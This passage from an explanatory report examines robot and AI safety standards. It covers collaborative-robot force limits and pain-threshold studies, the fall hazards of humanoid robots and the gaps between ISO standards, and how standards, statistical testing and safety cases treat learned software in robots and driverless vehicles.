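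At almost every point, the young men felt pain below ISO's limit but could bear more than the limit. At the fingertip, pain started at about the limit. The pelvis was a more worrying exception, because more than three-quarters of the men reached the most they could bear before the force reached the 180 N that ISO allows there. One likely reason so many limits are above the onset of pain is that IFA started from data on injuries.

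Sex makes a large difference at some points on the body. At the breastbone, the model fitted by Behrens and colleagues gives a 75th percentile of about 51 N for women and 97 N for men, both below ISO's limit of 140 N. They assumed a workforce that was 70% male when they calculated their proposed limits.

The rule that an impact may be twice as forceful as clamping is also rough. Using a blunt probe, Behrens and colleagues found that the threshold for impacts was on average 1.8 times the threshold for clamping, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the part of the body.

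How the robot makes contact matters just as much. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a 13 kg pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The pendulum struck with either a rounded cylinder or a narrower wedge, and the limbs were free to move. For the upper arm, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 N with the cylinder and 168 N with the wedge. Behrens, who worked on both studies, had earlier obtained 115 N using a disc 30 mm across on an arm strapped in place. The results for the thigh ranged from 204 to 311 N. ISO allows 300 N for the upper arm and 440 N for the thigh, more than any of these results for the same body part, but no single limit would suit every shape of robot.

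### Is there still a margin before injury?

Defenders of the limits can reply that a little pain does no lasting harm. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling start at about three times the force at which pain starts, and none of their 112 volunteers was injured. Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 skin photographs taken right after their tests. Most of the marks were dents or redness, and nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day.

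Han and colleagues' 2022 tests are more direct evidence because they exceeded ISO's limits at most of the body points tested. A few men had redness or bruises, and some points were still tender a day or two later, but a specialist found that nobody needed treatment. The researchers suggest basing limits on the most pain a person can bear, which would let robots work faster.

However, the factor of three is relative to measured pain thresholds, and ISO's limits are often well above those. On the abdomen, the limit is nearly twice the pain threshold that Behrens and colleagues propose and more than three times the threshold measured in the young men. There is also less evidence for impacts than for slow clamping. Volunteers stopped the pendulum tests at the first pain, usually below ISO's limit, so those tests can't show what a blow at the limit would do.

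### Measuring the contact

Padding, braking and collision detection change the force of a collision, so integrators measure it in the finished application. ISO/PAS 5672, which Zimmermann listed as new in 2024, sets out test methods. A typical measuring device has a spring in place of the body part, a soft cover in place of the skin and flesh, and a force sensor. A pressure-sensitive film shows where the force is concentrated. The tester puts the device where the robot could trap or hit someone, runs the robot and compares the readings with the limits.

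An American technical report covers similar tests. According to its summary on StandICT.eu, a website about standards, a robot with power and force limiting is not safe "out of the box". A gripper, a workpiece or a nearby post can change the result.

The measuring device doesn't always have the same stiffness as the body, so DGUV (2022) provides a table for converting the readings. In the spring model, force rises with the square root of stiffness, so a device with a 75 N/mm spring would read about 1.7 times the force on a chest, which has a stiffness of 25 N/mm. IFA has also developed a device whose mechanical properties are closer to those of a human body.

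*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* compares estimated collision forces with measured ones. In its tests, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s hit a clamping device 60 times. The measured force averaged 98 N, or about 117 N after correcting for extra foam on the device. The two estimation methods gave 175 N and 210 N, both above the measured force, and the paper concludes that both are on the safe side.

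That is true of the average, but the forces varied widely, with a corrected standard deviation of 53 N, partly because the result depended on when the robot received the command to stop. The lower estimate was only about one standard deviation above the average, so some contacts probably exceeded it. An integrator who measures a contact only once could easily get a low reading by chance.

Brief impacts are harder to measure because a fixed device can't move away as a hand would. The same team let the robot hit a bucket hung as a pendulum and calculated the force from how far it swung. Their video showed only that the contact lasted between 20 and 40 milliseconds. Doubling the assumed duration halves the calculated force, so the force is known only to within a factor of two.

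### Contacts and people outside the tests

A robot that passes a force test can still cut someone. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and their own tests used only blunt and semi-sharp probes. A force of 140 N on an area of 0.5 cm² produces 280 N/cm², well above ISO's limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand. Neither the force figure nor the pressure figure can be used to judge a needle or a blade, so the integrator has to cover the tool, redesign it or keep people away from it.

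Researchers have less data on the head and neck than on the limbs. Only 20 people took part in Behrens and colleagues' main tests on the head. The team's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could damage nerves, so the team estimated the muscle's limits by multiplying the temple's by 1.2. ISO's list of 29 body points doesn't include the eyes, ears or throat. Pain in the skin is also a poor measure of what a blow does to the brain, or of what happens if a startled worker falls.

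Repeated contact is another gap, because Behrens and colleagues designed their limits for contacts caused by human error or technical failure, which should be rare. Their volunteers felt several blows in a row, but none were bumped repeatedly on the same spot for a whole shift. An earlier draft of ISO 21260, which covers contact with moving machinery in general, grouped contacts into frequent, occasional and rare. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a later draft, now planned as a purely informative technical report. ISO had sent it back to the committee by February 2026.

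The volunteers were also healthier than many workforces. Han and colleagues' 2022 study excluded people with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma, and recommended at least six hours' sleep the night before. Yet *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* relies on ISO's limits for the face to argue that its robot was safe for the participants. The paper calculates a collision force of 31 N, less than half the limit of 65 N, but it derives that force from the robot's torque setting, and the limit comes from research on other people.

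The limits do not cover children. ISO restricts the robot standard to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and Behrens and colleagues required volunteers to be at least 16. A child's chest has less mass behind it than an adult's and may have a different stiffness, so the speed formula would need new values as well as a new force limit. If a company advertises that its home robot keeps the force on a person's face below 65 N, these studies provide no evidence that 65 N is safe for a toddler.

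## What happens when a new kind of robot does not fit the existing requirements?

Suppose the factory in the casting example replaces its bolted-down arm with a humanoid, a robot about the height of a person with two arms and two legs. The humanoid does the same job, and the worker still leans in every half hour to collect the stack. The light curtain detects the worker and sends its stop signal, and the control system cuts power to the motors, which makes the robot fall over.

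Full-size humanoids are still rare. Makers sold about 7,000 worldwide in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics press release (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use, along with high costs and the lack of a strong business case.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

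Machine safety usually treats a machine without power as safe. IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 stops the machine under power and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. This works for a robot arm because its base is bolted down and its brakes hold it in place.

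A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Suppose one is 1.7 m tall, weighs 70 kg and has brakes that lock its joints when the power fails, so it topples like a plank. Starting from a lean of 3 degrees, it takes a little over a second to hit the chest of someone standing 1.1 m away. By then its top is moving at about 3.4 m/s. When a plank hits something with its top end, its effective mass is a third of its total mass, here 23 kg. For that mass, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 permits only 0.46 m/s against a chest. At 3.4 m/s, the formula gives a peak force of about 2,100 N, compared with a limit of 280 N.

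The curtain is also too close to the robot. Its distance of 928 mm allows for a person moving towards the robot while the robot stops. If the robot falls outwards from the edge of its working area, its head lands more than three-quarters of a metre beyond the curtain.

One alternative to cutting the power is to leave it on and have the robot stand still. Balancing then becomes a safety function, so different faults count as dangerous. A fault that needlessly stops the motors isn't counted as dangerous in a robot arm, but it can make a balancing robot fall and knock someone down. The designer therefore can't simply reuse failure rates calculated for an arm.

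The required reliability is also hard to reach. Suppose balancing needs performance level d, which allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the robot needs all twelve leg joints working to stay upright. Even if nothing else could fail, each joint could contribute only 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range for the stricter level e. Failures of the battery, balance sensors and computer would also count toward the total, so the limit for each joint would be even lower.

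Another option is to lower the robot before cutting the power. In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes as designed to work close to people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot looks for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. If it sits down and then cuts the power to its motors, that would be a category 1 stop. But the robot needs power and working joints to sit down, so this doesn't help if the battery connection fails while it is standing.

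### Which standard covers a humanoid?

A committee writes a standard for the machines it knows, and the standard's scope section states what it does not cover. ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*, 2025) excludes healthcare, household products and service robots that the public can reach. It also excludes medical, military and police uses, and the lifting or carrying of people.

Inside a factory, the standard covers robot arms but not the hazards from the platform's movement when an arm is part of a mobile platform. When ISO's experts proposed a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, they pointed out that other standards leave out balancing robots or industrial workplaces. They noted that such robots were already in use. The table shows the gaps.

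| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and robot cells | Hazards of moving around; public places, homes and healthcare |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; after revision, service robots in general | Industrial robots |
| Draft for industrial mobile robots | Robots that travel around workplaces | Robots that have to balance |
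| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in workplaces | Public places and homes; robots that an operator steers throughout |

A company buying a humanoid robot has to decide where the robot will work before working out which requirements apply. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news summary, the same model could come under different standards on a production line and in a service job.

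ISO has also begun work on ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It would apply to robots that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 covers. Comments on a working draft closed in January 2026, so publication is a long way off.

### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the closest existing standard for a humanoid in a home or hotel. The 2014 edition was the first on the safety of personal care robots. The revision, drafted as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in both personal and professional service. It excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is in its scope, so it covers a humanoid sold for both warehouses and hotels.

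The draft deals with several hazards that a fixed arm doesn't have. It has separate clauses on power failure, sensing the surface the robot travels over, and instability while the robot is travelling, carrying a load or colliding with something. Most of its hazard clauses follow ISO 12100's order for reducing risk. A seventeen-page normative annex sets out how well the safety functions must perform. New clauses cover cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts.

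The draft gives less guidance on children. It refers to ISO 13855, the standard behind the light curtain calculation, and a footnote requires anyone who uses the figures to consider whether they suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children. The footnote gives no other figures, so a maker could meet the requirement by recording that it had considered this.

National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. Fourteen months later, ISO had still not published it, according to Le Fil Robotique. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO does.

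### The draft for robots that balance

The standard most likely to cover a humanoid in a factory is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which an ISO committee is drafting. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Because the definition depends on how a robot balances rather than how it looks, the standard can also cover a four-legged inspection robot or one that balances on two wheels. It does not cover a humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base that stays upright when switched off.

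The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This could matter because the International Federation of Robotics reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. A factory could have two identical humanoids, one walking by itself and one steered from a control room. Both would fall over if they lost power, but the draft would cover only the first.

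Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop a separate Part 2 on integrating the robot into an application. Even after Part 1 comes out, the company that puts a humanoid into the casting cell will have no equivalent of the integration rules that ISO 10218-2 provides for arms.

In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, so it still has to pass the enquiry and approval votes. Those votes and publication normally take 24 weeks, not counting time to deal with comments, so the standard is unlikely to appear before mid-2027. DIN records that work on a European edition began in January 2026.

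In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique summarized a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots. According to the summary, none of the texts had been published, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

### China's standards

China is writing separate standards for humanoid robots. In 2026 its market regulator approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation. The perception standard is a recommended standard meant to harmonise technical requirements and make robots from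 different makers easier to compare. The robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped to draft it.

None of the six subjects is safety itself, though some of the requirements may affect it. A standard that grades capability measures how well a robot performs. A robot that stays on its feet in 95 out of 100 shoving tests may earn a high grade for motion control, but a safety requirement has to address the five falls, for example by limiting how hard the robot can land on someone. An interface standard covers matters such as whether one company's gripper fits another company's wrist. Better grippers and better balance can both reduce accidents, but meeting either kind of standard doesn't show that anyone has assessed the remaining risk.

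In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. It also proposes methods for grading capability and a system of unique identifiers for robots. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the standards would cover testing, key technologies, platforms, applications and safety governance. Because they would cover so many subjects, it is hard to tell from the target how many will contain safety requirements.

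The ministry's most recent step is more directly about safety. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed an ethics standard, one of nine planned mandatory standards for humanoids. The other eight include standards for electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data recording. The ethics standard would apply to robots that work closely with people, including in childcare and care of the elderly. It would require a one-touch control for the robot's emotional mode and the user's consent before intimate contact. An inspector could easily check the control, but the standard would also forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, which is much harder to test. The public has until 9 December to comment.

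### Too early or too late?

ISO's history with service robots supports the case for waiting. In its proposal to revise ISO 13482, ISO explains that the market was at an early stage in 2014 and there was little experience of real use. The first edition therefore paid too little attention to the differences between types of robot, and some of its requirements did not reflect which parts robot makers could buy. ISO has still not published the revised edition, twelve years after the first.

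A standard for humanoids could have a similar flaw. If a committee required every humanoid to sit down when a person approaches, the rule would suit Digit 5 but might exclude a robot that could lower itself more safely in another way. The companies with products on the market also supply many of the experts, so an early draft can easily describe their designs. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary standards led by industry over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that this would also serve Agility's commercial interests.

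Waiting for a new standard also causes problems. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X have large advance orders for humanoids that will work without fences, but the standards for such robots are far from ready. Without a common standard, each maker chooses its own tests, so buyers can't easily compare the results. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were being adapted too slowly to keep up with the technology, and that there was less research on standards than on physical safety.

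The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also supports the case for acting early. Several manufacturers obtained certification under it, and ISO planned to use their experience in the revision. A flawed first edition can therefore provide some of the evidence needed to improve the second, if the committee revises it quickly enough.

The committee could resolve much of the dispute by separating what it already knows about falls from what it has yet to learn. Every two-legged robot can fall, so it is not too early to require an assessment of falls and control of the risk. Committees know much less about how often humanoids fall in ordinary use and how badly they injure people, so a numerical limit set now would rest on little evidence. ISO could put such limits in a technical specification, as it did for contact forces, although those limits stayed there for nine years.

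### What the general standards still require

If no specific standard covers a robot, its maker can still follow the general ones. Under ISO 12100, the designer of the casting cell has to identify the robot's fall as a hazard and first try to remove it. The robot's job is to stand between a conveyor and a bench, so a wheeled base that stays upright without power might work just as well. If the factory insists on legs, a shorter and lighter robot would do less damage when it fell. A fence strong enough to stop a falling robot would protect the worker, as long as its opening is further away than the robot can fall, but it would also remove much of the reason for buying a robot that can walk among people.

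The general standards also apply to the robot's battery, wiring, emergency stop and control system, but the maker has to decide how these requirements fit together in a machine that has to balance. For example, the performance level required by ISO 13849-1 depends partly on whether a person could avoid the harm. One maker might argue that a second is long enough to step away from a falling robot and choose level d for the balance function. Another might assume the person has their back turned and choose level e. Both could claim conformance to ISO 13849-1, even though the first robot's balance function could fail dangerously ten times as often.

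Agility says Digit 5 uses "proprietary AI algorithms" to detect people, but ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for that kind of software.

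## How can a standard set requirements for software that learns?

Suppose the factory in the casting example replaces the light curtain with a camera. A neural network, a kind of software that learns from examples, checks the images and stops the robot arm when it detects a person. Unlike the curtain, the network can ignore a casting that rolls through the opening. But the designer has to show that the network detects people as reliably as the curtain did.

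*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes functional safety as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. But a neural network can fail to detect a worker even if the hardware works and the code has no errors.

### Why the usual methods don't fit

The specification for a light curtain can fit in one sentence that a tester can check: if an object at least 30 mm thick blocks a beam, send the stop signal. Nobody can write an equally complete specification of what a person looks like in an image, because people crouch, wear hoods and carry boxes in front of their faces. Engineers instead collect thousands of images and label the ones that contain a person. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. A reviewer can read all those numbers and still not know which people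 the network will miss.

The network can also fail when nothing is broken. Suppose a worker in grey overalls bends down beside some grey castings and the network doesn't detect the worker. The camera and processor work, and the program runs as written. A failure rate calculated from component data, as in ISO 13849-1, omits this kind of failure, which could easily be the largest risk. The worker comes to the opening twice an hour. If the network misses one visit in 1,000, the robot fails to stop for a person about once every 500 hours. Performance level d allows one dangerous failure per million hours, so the network could miss only one visit in two million.

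A second channel would help less than it does with hardware. Two copies of the same network would miss the same worker, and even two different networks may share a weakness if they learned from the same images.

The network's behaviour also depends on its training data. If the engineers collected their images in summer, the network may do worse when workers put on thick winter jackets. Retraining it with winter images can change how it handles the summer ones, so the earlier test results may no longer apply. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, the "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation don't act as intended in the physical world. It also argues that existing ways of testing robots don't suit systems that keep learning. If the network in the casting cell kept learning after installation, the assessor's report would describe an earlier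 version of it.

### Guarding the network with something simpler

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the network out of the safety function. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI. A designer can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, or use AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

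The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing methods apply. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with the existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover what the standards don't. For Class III, they can't yet identify a sufficient set of methods. A small model whose every possible output an engineer can check might be in Class I. The network that looks for people would be in Class II at best.

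In the casting cell, the designer could put the light curtain back and use a network only to plan the arm's movements. A bad plan might make the arm drop a casting, but the curtain would still stop the arm when the worker reached in. The designer could calculate the curtain's performance level as before, without proving anything about the quality of the plans. A separate function would have to enforce the arm's speed limit, because how far away the curtain must be depends on how quickly the arm can stop.

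The network could still affect the risk. If its plans drove the arm up to the speed limit a hundred times a day instead of once a month, the speed monitor would have to work far more often, and a hidden fault in the monitor would be more likely to hurt someone.

This approach works when a simple sensor can recognise danger and the machine has a safe way to respond. A driverless car often has neither. To know when to brake for a pedestrian, the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian, which is the difficult task the network was meant to do. A car can use basic radar to brake for large objects straight ahead, but if engineers make the radar sensitive enough to detect every pedestrian, the car will also brake for drain covers and road signs. Stopping can also be dangerous on a motorway, just as cutting a humanoid robot's power is.

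TR 5469 is only a technical report, so no product can conform to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the same text as an Indian Standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), without adding any requirements. Many of the other documents listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards and research, are technical reports too.

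ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

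### Harm without a fault

Car makers had to deal with failures of this kind earlier than most robot makers. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* explains that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions but not whether the intended function is good enough. For example, it doesn't cover a camera that works perfectly but can't see when facing a low sun.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these cases. It defines its subject as unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency may be in the specification, if nobody considered low sun, or in a component's performance, if the engineers considered low sun but the camera still doesn't work well enough in it.

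Under the standard, engineers classify driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are known to them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. The table gives examples for a car that brakes for pedestrians.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Someone crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | Someone crosses in front of low sun, and tests show that the car brakes late |
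| Unknown | Someone crosses in a carnival costume; the car would brake, but nobody has tried it | Someone crosses carrying a large mirror; the car would not brake, and nobody has tried it |

The engineers have to shrink both hazardous groups. For the low sun, they can add a radar, which sunlight doesn't affect, or stop the car from driving itself in those conditions. For the mirror, they first have to discover the problem. They can drive on public roads, study near misses and let a simulator combine conditions at random. Once they find a hazardous scenario, they can deal with it as they did with the low sun.

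Engineers can't list the unknown scenarios, but they can roughly estimate how often a new one will occur. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about equal to the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If a fleet has recorded 50,000 encounters with pedestrians and 100 of them were the only one of their kind, the next encounter has about a 1 in 500 chance of being a new kind. The estimate doesn't show how many of the new kinds are dangerous, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into kinds.

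According to ISO, ISO 21448 leaves out functions that engineers already know how to verify, such as airbags and stability control. It also applies only to road vehicles, so the designer of the casting cell can borrow its method but can't claim conformance to it. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO lists a second edition that was still at the working draft stage in July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the learned component itself and extends safety requirements to the data. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might have to specify how many images of children, wheelchair users and wet streets the training data must contain, and keep the test images out of the training set. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form it can keep only until the end of 2030.

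### How much testing would be enough?

A reviewer can't verify the network by reading it, so the obvious alternative is to run it long enough to measure how often it fails. We can estimate how long that takes with a short calculation.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e<sup>−λt</sup>. For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it by luck:

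e<sup>−λt</sup> = 0.05, so t = 2.996 / λ, or about 3 / λ

For the level d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the test has to cover three million operating hours without a failure. One robot running nonstop would need 342 years. A thousand robots that each ran 4,000 hours a year would need nine months, but someone would have to put them to work before knowing whether they were safe.

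Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take around 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

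Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing a claim about injury rates takes less driving. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Driverless taxi companies have since driven far enough to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but they did so on public roads, after someone had already decided to allow the cars there.

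The formula also assumes that the test conditions match real use and that the system doesn't change. A million hours in a bright, tidy factory reveal little about how safe the system is in a dark, dusty one. If the company retrains the network, it strictly has to start counting again, although it may be able to argue that part of the old evidence still applies. Simulation can produce miles quickly, but it covers only the scenarios its developers built, and the simulated people move only as those developers expected.

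### Building a safety case

Testing can't provide all the evidence that a system is safe, so regulators and standards bodies have turned to the safety case, a structured argument that combines tests with other evidence. The European Union, citing the complexity of fully automated vehicles' systems, requires manufacturers seeking approval to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

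The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which UL first published in 2020 and had revised twice by 2023. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires the company to write a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, from sensor failures to people who behave oddly near the vehicle. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark for detecting pedestrians. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting and wrote an article on the standard, *What to include in an autonomous vehicle safety case*.

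A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, the evidence is what someone has measured or analysed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assessor independent of the designers then looks for gaps.

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. Its main claim is that the shuttle stops for pedestrians in its path. That is too broad to check, so the company splits it into smaller claims.

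| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Question from the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop within 12 m | It travels 4.2 m in the half second it takes to react and 6.9 m while braking at 5 m/s² | Brake tests with a full load | Did the tests include worn tyres? |
| It detects a pedestrian at least 20 m away, except in one encounter in 10,000 | This leaves 8 m to spare, or about a second | 30,000 test encounters with no late detection | Were any of these images in the training data? |
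| The test encounters resemble those in service | The company recorded them on the same streets at the same hours | Counts of children, wheelchair users and groups | Are there enough of each to tell? |
| The shuttle leaves service when it gets dark or wet | The detection rate applies only to dry daylight | Tests of the light and rain sensors | How far can it drive after the rain starts? |

The figure of 30,000 encounters comes from the same formula as before, 3 divided by the claimed rate of 1/10,000. The assessor's question about numbers in each group can show that this total is too small for some groups. If only 1% of the encounters involved children, the company has 300 of them. A clean record in those 300 supports a rate of one late detection in 100 for children, which is a hundred times weaker than the claim. The company has to record more encounters with children, drive more slowly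 near schools or add a second way of detecting children.

The assessor can also ask why one late detection in 10,000 is good enough. A shuttle that meets 200 pedestrians a day would detect one late every 50 days. Most of these pedestrians would be unharmed, because the shuttle can still stop if it detects them at 12 m. But the company has to support this claim with evidence that the table doesn't contain.

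UL 4600 also requires companies to monitor safety performance indicators after release. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim. Suppose the shuttles' logs cover 50,000 encounters in the first month. If the claim about detection is true, there should be about five late detections or fewer, and the probability of 14 or more is less than one in 1,000. If the logs record 14, the claim is almost certainly false, and the company has to act even though nobody has been hurt.

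The indicator is useful only if the company can recognise a late detection in the logs. The shuttle won't record a person it never detected. The company can look for people the shuttle first detected at 9 m who had been in plain view at 20 m, or compare the camera with another sensor. If both sensors miss someone, the count won't include that person.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. The forum adopted two texts with similar technical content because countries belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the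 difference. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. But the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

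Both texts apply to systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including systems that hand control back to a driver when those conditions end. Manufacturers need a safety management system, which auditors check, and a safety case for the driving system. They must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible. After release, they must monitor the vehicles and report serious events to the authorities, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety data.

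The texts on automated driving systems (ADS) contain few numbers. The forum's co-chair for this work said that the texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes a requirement from the draft template: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No test can show that a car will never cause a collision, so in practice the authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

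The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a careful driver would have slowed for a ball rolling into the road.

A guidance document should reduce such differences, but it will probably arrive after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. A working group will discuss the safety case provisions in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda on GlobalAutoRegs also includes "end-to-end systems", in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Separate claims about detection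 and braking, like those for the shuttle, would be harder to make for such a system, because it may have no separate step for detecting pedestrians. Final drafts of further amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the template with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States will almost certainly not copy the template into its own rules, in Sidley's view. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

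### Can a company argue its way to safety?

A company writes a safety case to get its vehicle approved, so it starts from the conclusion that the vehicle is safe, before it has the evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion, and that they should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

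The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its assessment of the fire hazard that probably caused the loss was wrong. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can catch this, and UL 4600 requires one. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, who signed off the work without checking it properly. Review therefore helps only if the assessor has the time, the skill and the freedom to refuse. Regulation No. 185 has an advantage because a government authority has to grant the approval. Consumer Reports warns that under the American system, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which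 the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough.

Another reply is to change how companies write the argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method that requires writers to record and answer reasons why each claim might be false. For the shuttle, one such reason would be that the camera had seen too few children. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle that ties the argument to the requirements, so that engineers can find a weak claim while they can still change the vehicle. Both ideas address Leveson's objection, but a team under pressure can still leave out doubts it doesn't know how to answer.

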